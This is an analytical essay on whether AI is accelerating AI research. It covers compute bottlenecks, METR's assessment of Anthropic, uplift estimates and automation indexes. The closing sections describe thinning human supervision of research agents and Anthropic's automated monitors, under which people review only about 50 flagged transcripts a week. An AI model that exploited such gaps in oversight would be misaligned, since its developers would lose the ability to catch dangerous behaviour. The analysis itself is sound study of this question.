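At an elasticity of 0, speeding up researchers gains nothing, as in the earlier example where one set of chips was always busy. This limit is stricter than Amdahl's law for a researcher's week, because there people can move the time they save to other stages, while a company can't quickly turn saved working hours into chips.

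Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. If compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace people with compute will buy much more compute per employee, while one that can't will keep roughly the same mix. The elasticity is the percentage rise in compute per employee for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute.

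They first estimated an elasticity of 2.58 using the raw quantity of compute, which means labour and compute replace each other easily. Useful tests may need to grow as models do, so they then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

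The reversal comes from two prices that moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Wages took up a shrinking share of research spending while a unit of compute became much cheaper compared with a researcher's wage. Companies responded by shifting their spending towards compute, as they would if it could replace labour. But models grew so fast that the price of an experiment near the largest size rose faster than wages. By this measure, companies spent a growing share on the input that was becoming more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

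The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct records of research compute, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This especially weakens the estimate based on large experiments, because it makes the number of such experiments constant by assumption, as they acknowledge. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation they fitted, which probably helps explain why the fit is nearly perfect. The raw-compute estimate rests on better data, but it changed when they added the size of training runs, which should not have happened if it were correctly specified.

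Whitfill and Wu also had to estimate many of the wages, and their staff numbers don't separate researchers from other employees. Later work has not resolved the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu helped write, still treats experiment compute as a possible bottleneck, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves the question to future research.

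METR, which had a closer view during its 2026 investigation of Anthropic, saw no evidence that experiment compute would become a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR added that it was not confident and that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic removed the supporting analysis from the public version. The finding counts against an elasticity near 0 at today's levels of uplift, but even an elasticity of 0.5 allows research to double in speed before the cap takes effect.

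### How much research can happen at once?

Trammell's objection applies even if labour and compute are good substitutes. In the usual models, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. He considers this implausible. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements.

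He proposes that useful research effort equals the total supply of researchers and equipment or the amount that current methods can divide up and coordinate, whichever is smaller. He calls those methods parallelization technology. Examples include software that lets a team of AI agents share a project and a simulator accurate enough to test many factory designs at once.

If these methods improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual forecasts hold. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but later. If they improve just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research could raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

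AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with everything the others know, and copies can share code and experiment logs directly. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain, which would raise the limit but not remove it. Nobody knows how high the limit is. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed period to see when additional agents mostly duplicate each other's work.

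### Slow, normal and automated companies

A thought experiment about slower staff suggests that the gains could be large despite these limits. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Lifland, compares three imaginary companies with the same total compute but very different amounts of labour. The H100 in the table is an Nvidia chip widely used for AI.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
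|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at today's median | Like today's companies after rapid hiring | All among the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers work 50 times faster than people, and SlowCorp is one whose staff work 50 times slower. Greenblatt thinks NormalCorp could match a year of SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of the time. He argues that if cutting labour that far slows progress by a factor of 10, increasing it by a similar amount should speed it up by at least as much. His best guess is a factor of 20.

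By this argument, people who believe that slower researchers would badly hurt progress but faster ones would hardly help need to explain why today's balance of people and compute happens to be where extra labour stops being useful. Researchers at a company of naturally slow thinkers could make the same claim about their own balance, and on Greenblatt's view they would be wrong.

One possible reason is that companies have already chosen the balance that suits them. A wheat farm that loses almost all its water loses most of its crop, but it gains little from having far more water than it needs. Greenblatt doubts this makes a big difference, because AI research has kept progressing while its compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an influential image-recognition model from 2012.

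A commenter replied that this growth proves little if only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, because the number of those grew much less. The same distinction reverses Whitfill and Wu's result. Greenblatt answered that an automated company could choose to train smaller models so that it could run many near-full-size experiments. He estimated that this might mean using about 1,000 times less training compute, equivalent to losing a little over four years of progress in algorithms. The commenter agreed the strategy was plausible.

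Intuition is also less reliable when comparing companies with such different resources. NormalCorp has 2,500 chips for each researcher, SlowCorp has 625,000 and AutomatedCorp has one. Today's research methods developed at companies much more like NormalCorp, so SlowCorp might do badly at first mainly because its methods don't suit its resources. It would probably do better if its staff had always worked with those resources, and the loss from slow labour would then be smaller than it first appears.

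The comparison also leaves out how long a single run takes. Taken literally, it would let AutomatedCorp spend five of its 50 years on one training run using 50,000 chips. In reality, the company would have a tenth of a year, so it would need to spread the run over 2.5 million chips. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore this difference, which in effect assumes that a run can be spread over that many chips well enough. At 20 times the normal pace, a year's worth of progress would have to fit into about 18 days, which is too short for a month-long training run.

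## How much has AI research sped up while people still direct it?

In October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, while people still directed the research. This is the central finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. The assessment comes closer to testing the cap than staff surveys do, because it starts from how fast the models improved.

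### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Their combined work equalled that of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

METR held about 15 interviews with key Anthropic staff. It also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently Anthropic had trained its models over the years, figures on training compute and headcount, and surveys in which each Anthropic team estimated its own gain from AI. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring AI's effect on research met often with METR. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive to share even with METR.

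Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and say where they depended on missing evidence. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

The doubling is a judgement. Most of the METR staff on the project consider it likely, but the team disagreed, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. They had reasons to expect less, since new improvements get harder to find and part of AI progress comes from larger training runs. A clear acceleration would therefore probably require some other input to grow a great deal.

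### What the benchmark index measures

METR's main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. A single benchmark is a poor yardstick over several years, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI developed, gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and chooses the values that best fit all the known scores. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

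score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

where k is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Neighbouring generations of models take some of the same tests, so the index can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if no single benchmark separates them well.

Anthropic calculates its own version, called AECI, which includes models it has not released. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a five-point rise in AECI roughly doubles a model's chance of succeeding at a given task. That can only hold for tasks the model usually fails, since the chance of success can't exceed 100%.

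METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which means about twice as many index points per year. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

Three unreleased models matter a lot to this result because they make it hard to argue that Anthropic made one large jump with Claude Mythos Preview in April and then went back to its old pace. As thezvi points out, someone could still argue that from the public models alone. The Indian Express reports that METR knew the unreleased models as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

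A single jump could have a cause that won't recur. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested several possible causes for Mythos Preview's high score. It might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging on the index. The model might also have used an unusually large amount of training compute, which would bring future progress forward without making it faster. Todd noted that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which could mean it is about five times as large. These explanations would be much less plausible if the trend stayed steep over several more models.

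### How firm is the figure of 1.9?

The confidence interval covers only one way of analysing the data. When METR analysed the data in other reasonable ways, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny. Including models from all developers brought the estimate down to 1.4.

METR offers two possible explanations for that gap. One is that the earlier figures for Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. If the old rate was about a third higher than measured, the 1.9 would fall to 1.4. The other is that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so a comparison that includes those companies could understate Anthropic's progress. METR separately lists an unusually slow period from 2023 to 2025 as a reason its estimate might be too high.

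The index also favours tasks with answers that are easy to check. METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks" and is less sure how far the acceleration extends to vaguer ones. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this difference is large. He writes that benchmarks leave out much of the mess of real work because they need tasks that a program can mark as a success or failure. He cites OpenAI data on the length of task its AI completes with 80% reliability in use at the company. Between June and October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's benchmark predicted. He uses little data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures, so his evidence does not directly contradict METR's estimate. But it suggests that doubling the index points gained per year could less than double the improvement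 in practical usefulness.

METR could also be underestimating the acceleration. Some growth rates rose further in the most recent data, and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world effect.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was using more compute every year, but the rate of growth had not increased. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, though it is very uncertain about this number.

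Causes other than AI probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speedup, but these don't explain why it lasted, Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI). The argument is plausible, since a single breakthrough usually gives a limited gain. It would be weaker if Anthropic had a run of breakthroughs that owed little to AI, and only the redacted evidence could show whether it did.

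Benchmark progress has sped up for other reasons before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several trend lines by how well each predicted data left out of the fit, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures. Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Evidently, a new kind of model can speed up progress whether or not AI helped to invent it.

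The 1.9 figure compares Anthropic's current rate of progress with its past rate, so some of the increase may have causes other than AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the overall research speedup from AI is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. If it accounts for half, the speedup is 1.45. Both calculations assume that the old rate would have continued without AI.

Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and less through work it did entirely by itself. METR saw signs that this autonomous work would soon matter more. So most of the speedup seems to have come while people were still deciding what to do and judging the results. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it.

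### Anthropic's changing account

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments about when to strengthen safety measures, includes a threshold for research acceleration. Cotra (2026) summarises the July 2026 definition in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase plausibly comes from AI automating that research. Rodriguez explains that by then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

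The company's public figures changed several times in 2026.

| When | Document | Anthropic's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| April | System card for Claude Mythos Preview | Index rising 1.86 or 4.28 times as fast, depending on the starting point |
| August | Risk report, public version | Faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Risk report, private version | Just below 2, and plausibly above it |
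| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| Before METR's report | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | 1.88 (95% interval 1.62 to 2.28) |

The two April figures come from almost the same scores. The figure is 1.86 if the faster trend starts at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28 if it starts one model later, at Opus 4.6, because the later start leaves very few models for estimating the slope. The Haiku 5.5 estimate is lower than METR's because METR also had scores for newer, unreleased models.

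*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The private version put the central estimate of the acceleration slightly below a factor of 2 and said the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that the public version understated the acceleration.

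Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, replied on the day METR published. In his full statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted many of METR's conclusions and said AI is speeding up the research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much". He defended the redactions, saying that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also promised a report within weeks on the company's own analysis and where it stands relative to the threshold.

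The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 came out within days. In it, Anthropic said the slope of the index had changed, whereas it had previously reported a one-time jump. It still did not count Mythos 5.2 as reaching the threshold. thezvi disputes that decision because 32 of Anthropic's 100 refits of the trend gave a factor of 2 or more. A day after the release, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document it had filed before selling shares to the public, to say that it had met the threshold. Anthropic said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models.

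Given these intervals, an estimate of 1.88 doesn't establish whether Anthropic was above or below the threshold of 2. The baseline matters more, because the policy uses the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much, while METR used Anthropic's average from March 2024 to October 2025. If that period was unusually slow, the speedup as the policy defines it would be smaller than 1.9.

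### How Cotra gets from doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

Ajeya Cotra infers from the public findings that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Cotra starts with "effective compute", a measure of capability equal to training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result with half the compute doubles effective compute. Because the two inputs multiply, their growth rates add. If larger training runs supply a third of normal progress, as Greenblatt assumes, algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If training runs supply half, algorithms must improve 3 times as fast. She estimates about 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and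 AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Cotra then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, which corresponds to a labour exponent of 0.5 in Greenblatt's conversion. With compute unchanged, researcher uplift must then be the square of the speedup in algorithms, so speedups of 2x and 3x imply uplifts of 4x and 9x.

Her last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, Anthropic offset this by adding staff and chips every year, which kept up its old pace. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the company needs more research effort to maintain the new pace. Since it cannot speed up hiring to match, the uplift from AI has to keep growing. Cotra thinks the necessary uplift may be about 10x after several months of faster progress, though she calls this very uncertain.

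A rough calculation shows how much the last step can add. Suppose algorithms improved at 2.5 times the old rate for three months. Researchers would have made seven and a half months of progress at the old rate. Under the old pattern, that progress would have taken four and a half months longer, and Anthropic's staff and chips would have grown in that time to help with the harder ideas. If staff grew by half each year and chips tripled, the product of the two would grow 4.5-fold a year, or 1.76-fold in four and a half months. Labour alone would have to make up that factor, so the required uplift would rise from 6.25 to about 11. After six months at the faster rate, it would be about 19.

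This step is harder to accept than the others because METR reported no sign of strong diminishing returns. Ordinary diminishing returns might still exist, or Anthropic might have found an unusually rich set of ideas that hadn't run out yet. If ideas did not become noticeably harder to find over those months, the estimate would stay at the 4 to 9 range from the first two steps instead of rising to 10.

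The next table applies the first two steps to METR's estimates. It assumes that AI causes 80% of the acceleration and that algorithms supply two thirds of normal progress. The labour exponents cover the range that Greenblatt considers somewhat plausible.

| Acceleration at Anthropic | Uplift if labour exponent is 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
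| 1.9 | 11 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 59 | 12 | 5.7 |

The uplift for a 1.9-fold acceleration could be from about 3 to 11, depending on the exponent. Cotra's exponent of 0.5 gives 4.3, well below 10. The difference comes partly from her adjustment for harder ideas and partly from crediting AI with 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration instead of all of a doubling.

### Staff reports of a twelvefold gain

Cotra notes that her estimate is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's staff say. In informal Slack polls in October, people using the most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, and three times the figure for Mythos Preview in March.

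Infobae reports that METR considers these polls very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into their answers, and a gain for one person doesn't translate into an equal gain for the company. The average also includes only people who used that model, and they may be the people it helps most. METR's earlier trial and survey showed how easily people overstate such gains.

The self-reports also imply faster progress than METR estimates. With a labour exponent of 0.5 and constant compute, a true 12-fold uplift would make algorithms improve about 3.5 times as fast and overall progress 2.6 times as fast. METR's best estimate for AI's contribution is a factor of about 1.7. The gap could exist because ideas are getting harder to find or because the exponent is lower, but exaggeration by staff is at least as likely an explanation. The match between 10 and 12 therefore only weakly supports either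 number.

The rise from 4 to 6 to 12 may be more informative than the individual figures. If people exaggerated by a similar factor each time, the true uplift also tripled between March and October. But the polls may have differed in their respondents and wording, and people used to newer models may have found it harder to imagine working without them.

### What a tenfold uplift would require

Under Amdahl's law, a 10-fold uplift is possible only if at most 10% of researchers' original working time stays at its old speed. For a 12-fold uplift, the limit is about 8%.

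In the illustrative week, the researcher would have to do 32 hours of work in 3.2 hours. Choosing experiments alone takes 4 hours, so they would need help with that too, and with analysis, meetings and writing.

Owen's participant P4 thought AI could take over work that fills 60% of their time. If AI made that work 20 times faster, everything else would have to go 5.7 times faster for an overall uplift of 10, so AI's help would have to extend far beyond coding. Even if that work became instant, the rest would have to go four times faster. An uplift of 4.3 is much easier to reach, because with the same 20-fold gain, the rest would need to go only about twice as fast.

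These conditions loosen when coding and other work can substitute for each other. The table shows the largest share of the original work that could stay at its old speed if AI did everything else instantly. The uplifts of 2.8 and 4.3 are derived from a 1.9-fold acceleration, using exponents of 0.7 and 0.5 respectively.

| Researcher uplift | Amdahl's law | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
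| 2.8 | 36% | 60% | 73% |
| 4.3 | 23% | 48% | 65% |
| 10 | 10% | 32% | 50% |
| 12 | 8% | 29% | 47% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, people could keep nearly a third of their old work at its old speed and still reach an uplift of 10 if they used far more of what AI does quickly. Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's code suggested an elasticity of at least 0.5, but that estimate depends on the extra code being useful. The true limits are lower than those in the table because AI isn't instant.

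The interviews at Anthropic make a large uplift less plausible, though they don't rule it out. If AI mainly assists, a person still spends some time on most tasks, and for a tenfold uplift that time must average a tenth of what it used to be. This could happen if a researcher asks a question, lets AI do the analysis and reads a short answer. It is less likely if the researcher has to check the work carefully, and human review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

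### A smaller uplift would also fit

Kwa used data from the second quarter of 2026 to estimate a central uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. If we use Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 and assume algorithms supply two thirds of progress, that uplift makes overall progress about 1.44 times as fast. This would explain roughly half of the acceleration METR measured, even if AI gave no help outside coding.

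Stronger models may explain some of the other half, since Anthropic had better ones by October than in the second quarter. AI may also have begun to help more with analysis and choosing experiments. Some of the acceleration may have had nothing to do with AI, or may reflect a baseline that was too slow. If METR's figure of 80% is right, AI would have to explain most of the other half. But Anthropic redacted the evidence for that figure, and METR says it may have underweighted progress from other causes.

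The low end of METR's range is an acceleration of 1.4, the estimate that includes all developers' models. Kwa's uplift by itself would produce slightly more than that. If this estimate is right, AI may have helped only with coding, and the cap of 2.5 that follows from P4's estimate has not been exceeded.

At METR's central estimate, with AI responsible for 80% of the acceleration and an exponent of 0.55, researchers would need an uplift of about 3.8. Under fixed proportions, that exceeds the cap from speeding up coding alone for every breakdown of researchers' time collected so far. It is just under P4's cap of 4 when AI takes over both coding and analysis entirely. Either AI was already saving researchers a lot of time on work besides coding, or researchers had changed their projects to make more use of code.

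Anthropic could help settle which explanation is right by publishing how its researchers' hours have changed. If a team's hours of analysis and planning had fallen as sharply as its hours of coding, that would support a large uplift. If those hours had stayed the same while the team ran many more small experiments, substitution would be the better explanation. If neither had changed much, other causes probably mattered more than METR thinks. METR saw surveys by team and some attribution of progress to individual staff, but the public version doesn't include enough of either to make this comparison.

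## Is the share of work that needs people shrinking?

A cap on speedup holds only while the share of work that needs people stays the same. If better AI cuts that share from 50% to 25%, the cap rises from 2x to 4x, and at 12.5% it is 8x. The caps derived from Owen's interviews could therefore be right for 2024 but badly out of date by 2026.

In the long run, the cap on speedup depends on whether some of the work will always need people. The table compares two invented cases. In one, AI halves the human share of the work every year. In the other, 10% of the original work always needs a person, and AI halves only the human share above that 10% every year.

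| Year | Remaining share, no floor | Cap | Remaining share, 10% floor | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 | 25% | 4 | 30% | 3.3 |
| 2 | 12.5% | 8 | 20% | 5 |
| 3 | 6.3% | 16 | 15% | 6.7 |
| 4 | 3.1% | 32 | 12.5% | 8 |

After one year, the cap on speedup is 4 if the human share of work can keep falling toward zero, and 3.3 if it can't fall below 10%. These would be hard to tell apart with today's rough measurements of researchers' time. After four years the caps are 32 and 8, and the second can never pass 10. A fast early fall in human work is therefore weak evidence about where the fall will end.

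Liang finds a similar divide between a small human share and none at all. In his model, better agents reduce the human effort per unit of work, but total human effort still grows with the size of the project. If the fraction of decisions that are new to the agent, and so need human judgement, drops from 10% to 1%, a project with 1,000 decisions needs 10 human judgements instead of 100, but a project with 10,000 decisions needs 100. Human effort stops growing with project size only when the agent no longer needs help with new decisions, and the model has no gradual transition between the two cases. Researchers who take on bigger projects as agents improve could therefore stay as busy as before.

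### A list of what AI research involves

Measuring the share of AI research that still needs people requires a list of the tasks involved. In April 2025, *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* said that nobody seemed to have seriously tried to make one. Epoch AI published a first version in June 2026, modelled on O\*NET, a database that economists use to break about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. O\*NET is too vague to use directly. The first task it lists for computer research scientists is analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, which covers almost everything an AI engineer does.

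Epoch AI's six categories follow the research cycle: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running things, analysing results, and communicating. "Running" includes watching training runs, keeping large clusters of chips healthy and keeping released models available to users, so the list covers much more than choosing, coding and interpreting experiments.

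Epoch AI's staff then rated each of the sixty-odd tasks from 0 to 5 for automation, based on how much of the task they thought current AI does.

| Level | What AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Works as before |
| 2, "assists" | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives the work and reviews all of it |
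| 3, "collaborates" | Large chunks, under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4, "leads" | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5, "autonomous" | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI tried to list two parts of a task separately when AI seemed likely to take them over at very different times. It made especially fine distinctions around research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will have it. These distinctions help with a problem in the older interviews, where "coding" could include a lot of judgement.

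Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective, and even perfect ratings would not show what share of the work still needs people, because the tasks take different amounts of time. If AI did 60 of 64 tasks and the other four had taken half of researchers' hours, the speedup would still be capped at 2x. Some tasks could also disappear without being automated, such as writing memos, which Epoch AI says AIs doing research might not need if they have other ways to communicate. It also warns that AI might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, which a list of human tasks would miss.

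### How much of its research does Claude lead?

In September 2026 Anthropic published an "R&D Automation Index" that rated its own work on Epoch AI's scale. The share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" (level 4) rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. No part that Anthropic measured had reached level 5, at which Claude would, without a person, find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it.

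IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report on the announcement, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude assigned the automation level.

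Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to rate AI's work is a weakness and that there is no standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Using a separate copy of Claude as the grader avoids the simplest kind of self-assessment, but the two copies may make the same mistakes. The ratings also depend on what staff wrote down. If a researcher spends an afternoon away from the computer rethinking an AI's plan, the record might make it look as if Claude led the work. The ratings could also understate AI's share, because work that AI does entirely alone may produce few Slack messages for Anthropic to sample.

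The jump from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how sudden the change was. About two thirds of the work was at level 3 in August, so a slightly more generous standard for "leads" could move much of it up a level. Steady improvement in Claude could do the same within a few months. The average level across all tasks would probably have changed more smoothly.

Other companies could produce the same index from their own records and have a third party check it, as Anthropic proposes in Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. A useful check would be to have outside researchers rate a sample of the 15,000 tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, then compare the two sets of ratings.

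### Why 26% does not mean a 1.35-fold speedup

Treating 26% as the share of work that AI has absorbed requires two assumptions that Anthropic's definitions contradict. The calculation leaves 74% of the work for people and gives a speedup of 1/0.74, or 1.35. It assumes that work Claude leads takes people no time and that Claude saves no time on anything else. People still supervise level 4 work, so the first assumption overstates the speedup. Claude also does large chunks of level 3 work, so the second understates it.

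The next table allows for both. It treats the index as if it were a breakdown of researchers' original hours, with 26% at level 4, 64% at level 3 and 10% unaffected. The stage speedups are invented.

| Speedup on work Claude leads | Speedup on collaborative work | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Instant | 1 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 3 | 3.1 |

The same index value is compatible with an overall speedup of 1.2 or 3.1. The speedup depends more on how much faster collaborative work gets than on how much faster the work Claude leads gets, because there is so much more collaborative work. For example, if the work Claude leads goes ten times faster and collaborative work goes twice as fast, collaborative work takes up 72% of the researchers' shortened week.

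In February, Claude led less than 1% of the work, which by the simple calculation would allow a speedup of only 1.01 times. But Anthropic's contributors were already merging far more code than before AI, so Claude must have been saving them time on work it did not lead. This is consistent with METR's finding that most of the speedup came from assistance.

Another problem is that the index describes Anthropic's tasks in 2026, while Amdahl's formula uses the hours that work took before AI. If much of what Claude leads is work staff would not have done without it, such as small repairs and extra dashboards, Claude could lead a quarter of all tasks while replacing much less than a quarter of the old hours.

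To calculate the remaining share from the index, Anthropic would also need data on how much human time each kind of task used to take and how much it takes now. A task that once took 8 hours and now takes 1 hour of supervision still needs an eighth of the original human time. If supervision took 4 hours, the task would count as AI-led on Epoch AI's scale, but AI would only double the person's speed.

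### How much help do OpenAI's agents need?

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model.

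OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes of its researchers' agent sessions, excluding unclear ones. From January to July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. But more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person 4 to 8 hours involved at least one human intervention.

An intervention could be a one-line hint or an hour of debugging, so this figure doesn't give the human time involved. Suppose a task takes h hours by hand and a hours of attention when an agent does it, and the agent succeeds with probability q. If the researcher has to do failed tasks by hand, the average time is a + (1 − q)h, and the stage speedup is

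1 / (a/h + 1 − q)

This is Amdahl's formula with the failure rate counted in the remaining share. If an 8-hour task needs an hour of attention and the agent succeeds 70% of the time, the speedup is 2.4. Halving the attention raises it only to 2.8, while cutting failures from 30% to 10% raises it to 4.4. A researcher would gain a lot from interventions that turn failures into successes, even if intervening takes some time. So a high intervention rate may partly reflect sensible use of the agents.

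In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026), who doubts that AI's self-improvement is strong enough to sustain itself, reads one of OpenAI's charts as showing little growth in the work its agents finish unaided. Success rates could still be rising. If agents went from succeeding at 50% of tasks to 70%, but the share of successes without an intervention fell from 60% to 43%, they would still finish only about 30% of tasks alone. Researchers would get more out of their agents, but the agents would need people as often as before.

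If Naam is right, OpenAI's figures and Anthropic's index conflict on whether people can be less involved. But the measures differ: under Epoch AI's definition, an AI can lead a task even if a person corrects it along the way, whereas Naam's reading would count that correction against the AI. Researchers may also have given their agents harder work as the agents improved, which would keep the intervention rate high even if each kind of task needed less help.

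As agents do more work, people have less time to supervise each hour of it. Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days per day of human work, or about 25 hours per researcher per day. A researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day supervising could give each agent-hour about 19 minutes. If agent hours doubled again, that would fall below 10 minutes. Unless agents come to need less attention per hour, people will check less of their work.

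Anthropic has already handed most of one kind of supervision to AI. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens, and another system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. People look at about 50 of the highest-priority cases. This monitoring is meant to catch dangerous behaviour rather than bad research, but it shows how little of the checking can be left to people if a company is willing to trust automation with the rest.

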